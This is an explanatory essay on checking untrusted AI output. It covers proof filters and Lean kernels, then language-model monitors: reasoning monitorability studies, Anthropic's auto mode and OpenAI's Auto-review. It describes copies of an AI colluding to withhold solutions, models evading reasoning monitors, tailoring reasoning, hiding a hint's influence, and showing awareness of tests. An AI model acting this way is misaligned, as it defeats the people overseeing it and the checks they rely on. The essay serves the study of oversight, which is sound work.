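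A commenter, jimrandomh, defended the scheme by arguing that if each copy ranks avoiding punishment above everything else, the other copies can offer it nothing that would make up for being punished. Christiano agreed that the paperclip-and-staple plan would defeat his scheme if the AIs valued later control of the world more than their immediate reward. But he thought people could build an AI with the opposite preference, such as one that cares only about producing its first paperclip as soon as possible.

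In 2012, Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, asked whether Christiano still believed this and pointed him to *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In that thought experiment, a paperclip-maximizing AI controls a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. It has control because the millionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit were even, a staple-maximizing AI would control a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. Before they knew the digit, both AIs would have gained by agreeing that whichever got control would give it to the other, since an even chance of 10^20 is better than an even chance of 10^10. Once the paperclip AI knows the digit, it gains nothing by keeping the agreement. Dai asked whether it should keep it anyway, and the commenters did not settle the question, but an AI that had committed to the agreement in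 advance would hand over control.

Dai pointed out that copies of the AI might all make the same commitment before any of them had found a proof. In the four-bit puzzle, honest copies earn three rewards from eight questions, and withholding reduces this to two. A copy that agrees to withhold before it knows its question therefore gives up a one-in-eight chance of a reward. In return, the dangerous solution reaches the world, which every copy may want. The fifth copy would refuse this deal if it first considered it after seeing its question, but it may already have committed itself by then.

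Another commenter, cousin_it, raised the broader worry that an AI considering many possible worlds outside its box may work out that other AIs probably exist, and conspire with them. In a note added to the post, Christiano described a related case where an AI declines a reward because it fears it is in a simulation and the real reward depends on declining. In a second note, he wrote that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referred readers to Dai and cousin_it. In his reply to Dai, he called the original problem "not pinned down enough to be challenging rather than incoherent".

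These arguments do not show that copies of a real model would coordinate. A copy that put its own reward strictly above everything else would refuse even a small extra risk of punishment, unless an escape could secure its reward. But the scheme was supposed to be safe against an arbitrarily clever and hostile AI, so it needs a guarantee about that AI's preferences. Christiano conceded that nobody had the theory to prove that a rational agent would behave as the scheme requires.

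### What survives

By coordinating, the copies can change which valid solution comes out, or prevent any from coming out, but they cannot get an invalid one past the program. In the worst case, they have the same choice that a single model would have if the owners released any valid solution it sent, so owners who would be content with any valid solution are no worse off than with a single model.

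The objection is also weak when only one answer is correct. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors, so a model asked to factorise 8,051 can either give 83 and 97 or fail. The program can release the factors themselves, provided it always prints them in the same order. A hostile model can still choose when to fail, which may steer the owners towards some questions and away from others.

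A bare "found" is also useful when people mainly need to know whether a statement is true. In mathematics, though, people lose much of a proof's benefit if they can't see it. One commenter asked Christiano what people could do with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they couldn't do by assuming it. Another replied that major proofs usually reveal deeper structures. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, brought great progress on a broader conjecture, which other mathematicians fully proved a few years later.

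### Proving that there is no solution

Copies can withhold solutions undetected because the filter accepts "not found" without evidence. A solution proves that one exists, but nobody knows a general way to give a short, checkable proof that none exists. One commenter suggested making the AI prove that its solution was the shortest. Christiano doubted that even a very capable AI could prove this about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or that its argument would be short enough to check.

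Interactive proofs can sometimes establish such negative claims. In an interactive proof, a weak but trusted verifier questions a strong but untrusted prover, and the questions depend on random choices that the prover cannot see. Suppose the prover claims that two grid diagrams have different structures, meaning that no renaming of the substations turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one diagram by tossing a coin, shuffles the substation names and asks the prover which diagram it started from. If the structures differ, a strong prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and its chance of being right in 20 repeated tests is about one in a million. The verifier never has to compare the diagrams itself, which can be very hard when they are large.

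A verifier must ask random questions to check claims that lack short certificates. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that, with random questions, it can check any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take an astronomically long time.

In the four-bit puzzle, the fifth copy would then have to supply a solution that starts with 0 or convince the verifier that none exists. If it withholds 0110, it can do neither, except for a negligible chance of passing the check by guessing. The owners would see that the question had no proven answer, and they could stop instead of moving on to strings that start with 1.

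This requires much more of the model than Christiano's scheme, in which a copy that can't find a short proof fails. Here, it must show that no such proof exists. The theorem guarantees that a prover with enough computing power can convince the verifier, but the work may be impractical even for a very capable AI. The AI could also still refuse, so its owners would have to choose their sequence of questions in advance to stop the AI from steering it. Researchers have trained language models to play similar roles in prover-verifier games and debates, but without the theorem's guarantee.

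### Encrypted boxes

A computer gives off heat and radio waves as it works, and a sufficiently capable AI might use them to affect the world without going through the filter. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, the post before the one about proofs, Christiano proposed running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Someone who holds encrypted versions of 3 and 4 can produce an encrypted 7 without learning any of the three numbers. With a fully homomorphic scheme, a computer can run an entire program this way.

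The owners encrypt the AI and run it on a machine that doesn't have the decryption key. They then delete the AI and run the filter on its output, also under encryption. They decrypt a single bit, which tells them whether the output passed, and decrypt more only if it did. If the AI could affect its surroundings in a way that a computer could detect, someone could use that effect to tell its encrypted run from a harmless program's, which would break the encryption. The guarantee that the AI can't do this therefore depends on the mathematical assumptions behind the encryption and on keeping the key secret. Christiano acknowledged that the known schemes were very inefficient.

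Christiano wanted to use the encrypted box to obtain a second AI that a program could certify as friendly. Yudkowsky objected that the proof methods he had in mind would preserve the good intentions of an AI's builders as the AI modified itself, but would not be strong enough to vet a finished AI from a hostile superintelligence. Christiano agreed that the weak point was the test, not the quarantine. Like monitor-only routing, the encrypted box does not improve the check.

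### Lean and its kernel

Mathematicians already use the kind of filter that Christiano needed. People or AI models write proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and a computer checks them. The software that helps find a proof is large and complicated, but nobody has to trust it. It produces a fully detailed proof, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed logical rules. A fault in the rest of the software may stop Lean from finding a proof, but it should not make the kernel accept a wrong one.

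Users still have to trust the kernel, the computer and the axioms. One of Christiano's commenters estimated that very good software has about one error per 10,000 lines, which is a reason to keep a kernel small. Independent programmers have also written other checkers for Lean proofs, so a bad proof would have to exploit errors in more than one program. Gödel's incompleteness theorem concerns statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove, and it limits programs that search for proofs. A checker only has to go through the proof it is given, so the theorem doesn't support another commenter's claim that a secure filter is impossible.

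In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by its Astra model, with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs of all ten. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no uses of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Authors can also add their own axioms, so a careful reviewer has Lean list every axiom that a proof uses. OpenAI did not publish the model's working reasoning. According to Willison (2026), it released only a separate document in which a model reconstructed how the proofs came together. Lean's kernel can still check the proofs, because the check does not depend on how the model found them.

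People must still read the formal statement, because the kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be what its author meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose a grid engineer defines spare capacity as a transformer's rating minus its load, both in megawatts and written as natural numbers, and asks for a proof that spare capacity never falls below zero under schedule 11. If the rating is 100 and the load is 120, Lean computes a spare capacity of 0. The theorem is therefore true of every schedule, including those that overload the transformer, and the kernel will correctly accept its proof.

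A person who knows Lean's rule can spot this by reading two lines. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so people can check the statement and leave the proof to the program. But the statement may rely on many definitions, and an error in any of them can change its meaning. If the model writes both the statement and the proof, it can write a statement that looks right but means something else. The operator should therefore write the statement before the model starts work.

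### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include claimed proofs of several famous conjectures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

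Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a certificate in the form of a Lean version. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of 372, and the other 216 rely on ordinary mathematical prose. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presented its attempts at ten research problems in February, had already said that correctness in such work was hard to establish without expert review.

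The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. The wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a construction that the other two depended on. A kernel rejects a proof step with a wrong sign, but it can't detect a wrong sign in the statement being proved. Some of the 14 revisions repaired proofs, which a kernel can check, while others changed statements, hypotheses or citations, which people have to judge.

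Independent review of the rest will take much longer, because experts often need months or years to check a major proof. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

Strict monitor-only routing would have avoided part of this burden. OpenAI would have released only the formal statements that passed the kernel, each marked "proved". Mathematicians would have had about 156 statements to read and no prose from the model. They would also have lost any new techniques in the proofs, which many of them value most. The full manuscripts do not always make these techniques clear either. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) describes an article by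 a mathematician whose senior colleague tried to read a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him. The colleague found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee.

A kernel also doesn't check whether a result is new, important or properly credited. Lean had accepted all ten August proofs, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

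The mathematician whose article Channel 24 describes also asked a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the headline results, and it dismissed the result as a serious hallucination. That may be correct, but a language model can reject a sound proof because the claim seems too good to be true, whereas a kernel rejects a proof only when a step breaks a rule.

### What cannot take this form

Christiano thought a program could also check a physical theory against a large body of experimental data. But a theory can fit all past data and still be wrong about the next experiment. Another danger, in Christiano's example, is a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies but is also a destructive AI. The filter tests only the properties someone has specified. He argued that stating exactly what a commercial program should do is harder than anything mathematicians have yet formalised.

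A program can check part of the case for schedule 11 by simulating how the grid would cope with single faults. But the simulation cannot show that the load forecast for week nine is right, that an ageing transformer can still carry its rated load, or that a repair crew will finish on time. If the rationale includes the claim that the forecast is too low because a new data centre will open early, no fixed program can assess whether that claim is credible. A diagnosis, a budget forecast or advice on a treaty depends even more on premises like these.

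An operator can have a program check the calculations and leave only the premises to judgement. That gives a hostile model fewer places to hide a false claim, but it will put the claim in the premises, which the program cannot check. Judging whether the premises are plausible requires reading ordinary prose, so if people are not to read it, the monitor has to be a language model.

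## What language-model monitors are shown

The operators of a language-model monitor have to decide what it reads. OpenAI and Anthropic already run such monitors, mostly on agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by issuing commands and using other software. What the monitors read varies. Some of OpenAI's monitors read a model's private working reasoning, which users never see. In another OpenAI product, the monitor reads what the agent tells the user but none of its private reasoning. Anthropic has a monitor that approves an agent's commands without reading any of the agent's explanations for them.

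### Reasoning that users cannot read

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to write long reasoning before each answer. Developers paid for the reasoning tokens but could not read them. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it might one day want to monitor the reasoning "for signs of manipulating the user". OpenAI said this would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so it could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or to please users. It also did not want users to see reasoning that might be unaligned.

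That is close to the argument for monitor-only routing. But OpenAI also gave user experience and competitive advantage as reasons. Willison, a software developer, interpreted competitive advantage as keeping rivals from training their own models on the reasoning. He called the policy a big step backwards for developers, who need to know how a model has handled their prompts. OpenAI had a commercial motive to hide the reasoning, so its decision is weak evidence that hiding it improves safety.

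OpenAI also withheld only o1's raw reasoning, which the model had not written for a reader. Monitor-only routing would withhold the explanations written for readers as well. ChatGPT users still saw a summary of o1's reasoning and the answer itself, which could include many paragraphs of argument for its conclusion.

Providers still differ in what they release. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), OpenAI gives developers only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic lets them choose between the raw reasoning, a summary and no text. Google displays the full reasoning in its web console, but software that calls its models gets only a cryptographic signature. Such a signature lets a provider confirm that its own model wrote the earlier reasoning that a developer's program sends back during a longer exchange.

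A monitor needs more than the summary that may be enough for a curious user. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank the available material by how close it is to the model's actual computation. The activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it runs, are closest, followed by the raw reasoning, processed versions such as summaries, and finally explanations for users. Each step away can lose or distort information. A summary can drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In the grid case, it might leave out the overload in week nine, which is what the monitor most needs to see.

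Hiding the reasoning from customers also keeps it from outside monitors. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and had access to its reasoning for two days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo compared how often Astra and the older GPT-5.5 showed awareness of being tested. Apollo used GPT-5.5 instead of Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, compares that developer's model with GLM-5.3-Flash partly because GLM exposes its full reasoning.

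A grid operator that rents a model would have the same difficulty if the provider returned only summaries, because the operator's monitor could not read the model's full reasoning for schedule 11. The operator could ask the model for a justification, trust the provider's own monitoring, or choose a model that exposes its reasoning but may be less capable.

### What a monitor learns from working reasoning

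In December 2025, OpenAI measured how much monitors gain from seeing a model's working reasoning, using 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In some evaluations, the researchers changed something about the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to say whether the change influenced the model's answer. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model had taken. In the rest, the monitor had to predict a measurable property of the model's output, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding test.

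The study scored monitors with a measure called g-mean², which in its basic form multiplies the share of real cases the monitor flags by the share of other cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Tests that add a hint need to account for runs in which the model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose the planning model picks schedule 11 in 6 of 30 runs. The researchers then add a note saying that head office prefers schedule 11, and the model picks it in 21 of 30. It would probably have picked schedule 11 in about six of those 21 runs without the note. The note therefore changed the choice in about 15 of them, or 71%, and a good monitor should find its influence in roughly that share of the 21.

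With only 30 runs on each side, a useless note will often seem to have a small effect by chance. The original study kept every problem with an apparent positive effect, so it sometimes penalised monitors for missing an influence that did not exist. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by using 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to score the monitor. The December study had appeared to show one model becoming harder to monitor late in its training, on a test of deliberate underperformance, but this was an artefact of the old method.

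In almost every setting, monitors that read the working reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning also helped. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, did not noticeably reduce monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined. The weakest result was very low monitorability in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This is a concern for an adviser whose users may already have a favourite schedule.

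More capable monitors generally did better, and so did monitors that spent longer reasoning about each case. The advantage of capable monitors is a problem for monitor-only routing, because a monitor's weakness is often part of the reason to trust it. An operator can partly get around this by having a weak monitor think for longer instead of replacing it. When OpenAI tested this on its o4-mini model, monitors improved faster with extra computing if they could read the working reasoning.

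An operator can also choose a model that is easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and more of its thinking ends up in text that a monitor can read. OpenAI calls the extra computing and any small loss of capability a "monitorability tax". Maintenance planners with months to spare could accept it more easily than a company whose customers expect instant replies. The comparison between smaller and larger models is only suggestive because OpenAI trained each model just once.

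The monitor can also ask questions. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote before replying. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning had been short, and repeating the question helped further. Monitors gained less when they saw only the model's replies. OpenAI concluded that models are not forthcoming in their answers but reveal more in their reasoning. It tried only a few kinds of question and calls the results preliminary. The method suits monitor-only routing because the monitor can question the model about schedule 11 for an hour and the staff still receive at most 4.1 bits.

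A monitor doesn't need a complete record of how the model reached its answer. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers and never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that can work out 2 × 2 can still follow the reasoning. Missing steps are a bigger problem when the monitor is much weaker than the model, because a strong planning model may skip steps that are as easy for it as 2 × 2 but that the monitor can't fill in.

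*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a different measure, which looks for such gaps directly. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on difficult problems. Emmons and colleagues caution that these ratings do not replace tests of models that deliberately evade monitoring.

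A high score can also make the reasoning seem more useful to the monitor than it was. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the prompt cited an authority. A simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the experiment could not show that the reasoning had helped. OpenAI's study avoids this problem by comparing monitors with and without access to the reasoning.

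### What the reasoning leaves out

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared reasoning and answers in 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. He added misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or supposedly leaked information, to 498 exam questions. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer for words acknowledging the hint.

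| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A monitor that saw only the answers would find no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases, compared with about one in eight if it also saw the reasoning. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Models usually mentioned a professor's opinion in their answers, but they tended to leave out supposedly leaked information.

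Young's exact figures are uncertain because his keyword search misses paraphrases and can count words such as "source" or "pattern" when they have nothing to do with the hint. These false matches are more likely in thousands of tokens of reasoning than in a short answer, so length alone may explain some of the difference between the two. Young doesn't claim that the models intended to deceive anyone. He suggests that they may learn to leave suspicious-looking admissions out of their answers because training rewards only the answer.

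OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. According to the system card, OpenAI ran an updated version of the December tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and varied what the monitor could read.

Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor at most lengths of reasoning. Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing, so monitors often had little to find. When it wrote at length, most of the gap closed. But Astra remained harder to monitor at any length in two sets of tests, one of which used health questions to which the researchers had added a patient's opinion. The added information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Such text may look like working reasoning, but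 it is no more useful to a monitor than a justification.

Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gain was real, because Astra's final answers cited the added information more often in some tests. OpenAI attributes the gain in other tests to errors by the monitor or flaws in the test. Monitors that saw everything, including the model's reasoning, generally did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, but still did much better than monitors that didn't see the reasoning.

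OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when researchers instructed it to. The company released the model partly because its alignment tests showed Astra respecting security and safety limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

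A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down gives a monitor nothing to read. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra can also control its written reasoning better, which OpenAI measures by telling models how to write it, such as only in lowercase letters. A model that can change its reasoning on request might also tailor it to a monitor.

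Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times so that the model can do more computation before it writes the next token. Several safety researchers told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further, which could make models' reasoning completely opaque to people. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

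Models' written reasoning appears likely to keep getting harder to monitor. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which examines what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Models could do more without written reasoning when they had better base models or certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over it. The researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

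OpenAI has responded partly by giving its monitors more than text. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system with several layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, small classifiers first scan a model's activations and pass on anything suspicious, along with a random 5% of the rest. A language model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds cause for concern, an investigating agent goes through the available transcripts and can run code to check the evidence. OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs and its internal coding work skip the scan and go straight to the language model. An activation classifier never reads the model's arguments, but it gives only a warning, so a language model still has to work out what happened.

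### Auto mode

Anthropic's Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. It originally asked users to approve each command or change to a file, and they approved 93% of requests, often without paying much attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a language model decides instead. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the user's project. The model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks the rest.

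The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of the commands, and the commands' results. It removes the messages and descriptions so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call", and the results because files and web pages may contain planted instructions. The user can still read the agent's messages, so auto mode is almost the reverse of monitor-only routing, which sends an agent's explanations to monitors instead of people.

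In each check, the classifier first gives an immediate yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning in writing before it decides. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
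|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it comes from only 52 cases, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic considers the result a large improvement for people who had turned off approval altogether, but not a replacement for careful human review of important infrastructure.

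When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier performed worse on the overreaching actions. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's own framing less influence over the decision. The test doesn't separate these two effects, and it added messages and results together, so the agent's messages may account for only part of the drop. When Anthropic instead removed even the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

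Some extra information does help the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the classifier now receives more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a destination for code is public or private, and more detailed rules for handling data. After these changes, its miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. The surrounding software can look up facts about the surroundings itself, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's claims about them.

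The same report compares auto mode with people. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests blocked only about 5%. Mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for the testers, which may have made them careless. They also had to judge one request after another, while control-room staff would review a single maintenance schedule.

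A classifier can work without explanations here because a command usually shows what it will do. If the user asks for a spelling correction and the agent issues a command to delete a database, the monitor can detect the mismatch without an explanation. In the grid example, however, a monitor that receives only "choose the best schedule" and "11" cannot tell whether the choice is good. It needs either the reasons for the choice or data and tools to examine the schedule itself.

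### Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It has to ask before it does anything outside these limits. Since April 2026, users have been able to let a second agent answer these requests, an arrangement OpenAI calls Auto-review.

The reviewer gets more text than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the updates Codex has shown the user, relevant commands and their results, and the action Codex proposes. It can look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It doesn't receive Codex's private reasoning. If it refuses a request, it sends its reasons to Codex, which must find a safer method or stop and ask the user.

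*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this works inside OpenAI with a set of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

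On synthetic tests, the reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions that came from certain kinds of planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. To guard against such a model, they recommend other methods, including monitors that read the model's working reasoning.

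The totals for auto mode and Auto-review look similar, but they measure different things.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 actions | Real actions by employees' agents | An illustration of internal use, mostly actions that needed no approval |
| Actions blocked | 0.4% | 0.07% of all actions, or 1% of those reviewed |
| What a block means in these figures | A false alarm | Any refusal, whether right or wrong |
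| Overreaching actions tested | 52 real cases | Synthetic cases |
| Overreaching actions missed | 17% | 9.7% |

OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is low mainly because the sandbox had already dealt with most of the actions. The miss rates are also hard to compare, because synthetic cases can be more or less obvious than real ones. Auto mode missed 17% of real overreaching actions but 5.7% of synthetic data leaks. The products also use different models and rules, so the figures cannot establish whether a reviewer does better with or without the agent's messages.

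Anthropic has commissioned a direct comparison, but it doesn't answer that question either. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested both products on 72 scenarios with planted instructions, running each ten times. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the difference came from the underlying models. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

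### What reveals and what persuades

OpenAI's monitors do better when they read a model's reasoning, but Anthropic's classifier does worse when it reads an agent's messages. This is because the agent uses its messages partly to justify what it has done or wants to do next, though they can also contain useful facts. A model's reasoning is more likely to include an admission that a hint determined its answer, or a plan that the final answer leaves out.

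| Arrangement | Working reasoning | Messages to the user | Actions | Results of actions | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of Astra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The answer and at most a summary of the reasoning |
| Auto mode | No | No | Yes | No | The agent's messages |
| Auto-review | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent's messages |
| Monitor-only routing | Yes, if available | Yes, as a justification | Yes | If the operator includes them | The answer and the verdict |

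Anthropic regards its classifier and the monitoring of a model's working reasoning as complementary. The classifier may block a command even when the model's reasoning hides its intentions, and the reasoning may reveal those intentions when the commands look harmless. An operator can run the two checks separately, so that the reasoning cannot influence the monitor that judges the action.

Auto-review fits this distinction least well, because its reviewer reads the text that can persuade instead of the text likely to reveal the most. OpenAI doesn't explain this choice in its documentation. One possible reason is that Codex stores the reviewer's transcripts on the user's computer, so if the reviewer read the private reasoning, a copy might end up where customers could find it. A company that hides reasoning for commercial reasons may also have to hide it from monitors that run on its customers'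 machines.

Working reasoning could become less revealing if training rewards it for satisfying a monitor, because the model could learn to write it for a reader. Astra's independent-looking grounds for its answers to health questions suggest that reasoning can resemble text written for a reader even without such training, since OpenAI is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure of this kind. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned.

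For schedule 11, the operator would do best to give the monitor the raw working reasoning, together with load forecasts and equipment ratings from its own records. The monitor could then compare what the model wrote with facts the model did not supply. But if the provider withholds the reasoning, or the model barely writes any, the monitor has to judge a justification instead. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can be difficult. They gave a jury of three language models the reasoning and conclusions from a set of computer-security analyses, along with the correct answers. Of 34 analyses that human experts had judged incorrect, the jury marked only four as incorrect.

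## When a weaker monitor cannot judge the explanation

To judge an explanation, a monitor needs three separate abilities: telling whether the conclusion is right, whether the argument for it is valid, and whether it knows enough to say. A monitor that ran its own power-flow simulation could find that schedule 11 is unsafe without following the argument. Another monitor could confirm that every step follows from the load forecast without knowing whether the forecast is right. If it doesn't notice that it lacks this knowledge, it will return "accept" anyway. The jury that missed most of the faulty security analyses had the correct answers, so its main difficulty was judging arguments.

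### Better judgement or just more acceptance

Researchers test these abilities by giving a language model answers already known to be right or wrong. They call the model a judge, but it does a monitor's job. Its *hit rate* is the share of wrong answers it rejects, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of right answers it rejects. A monitor that rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%, so the hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

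Suppose the planning model gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. Without an explanation, the monitor rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. With an explanation, it rejects 67% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. These figures are invented, but the 13-point drop in the share of wrong answers rejected is about what one of the studies below measured. Over 1,000 answers, the monitor would do the following.

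| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 100 | 80 | 67 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 900 | 90 | 45 |
| Answers accepted | 830 | 888 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 20 (2.4%) | 33 (3.7%) |
| Correct verdicts overall | 89.0% | 92.2% |

The monitor's overall accuracy goes up, but the number of bad schedules reaching the staff rises by about two-thirds. An operator who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped.

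Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two things that can change here. Let z turn a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. *Discrimination* is then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

and the *criterion*, or how readily the monitor rejects, is the average of the same two z values. In the example, d′ hardly moves (2.12 without explanations and 2.08 with them), while the criterion falls from −0.22 to −0.60. The monitor is no better at telling good schedules from bad ones and just accepts more of both.

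How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. If half its answers were wrong, explanations would raise the share of wrong answers among those accepted from 18% to 26%. A hostile model has no fixed error rate, because it can send good schedules all year and a bad one in the week when a blackout would do the most damage. That bad schedule has a 20% chance of being accepted without an explanation and a 33% chance with one.

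### Weak and strong monitors given the same reasoning

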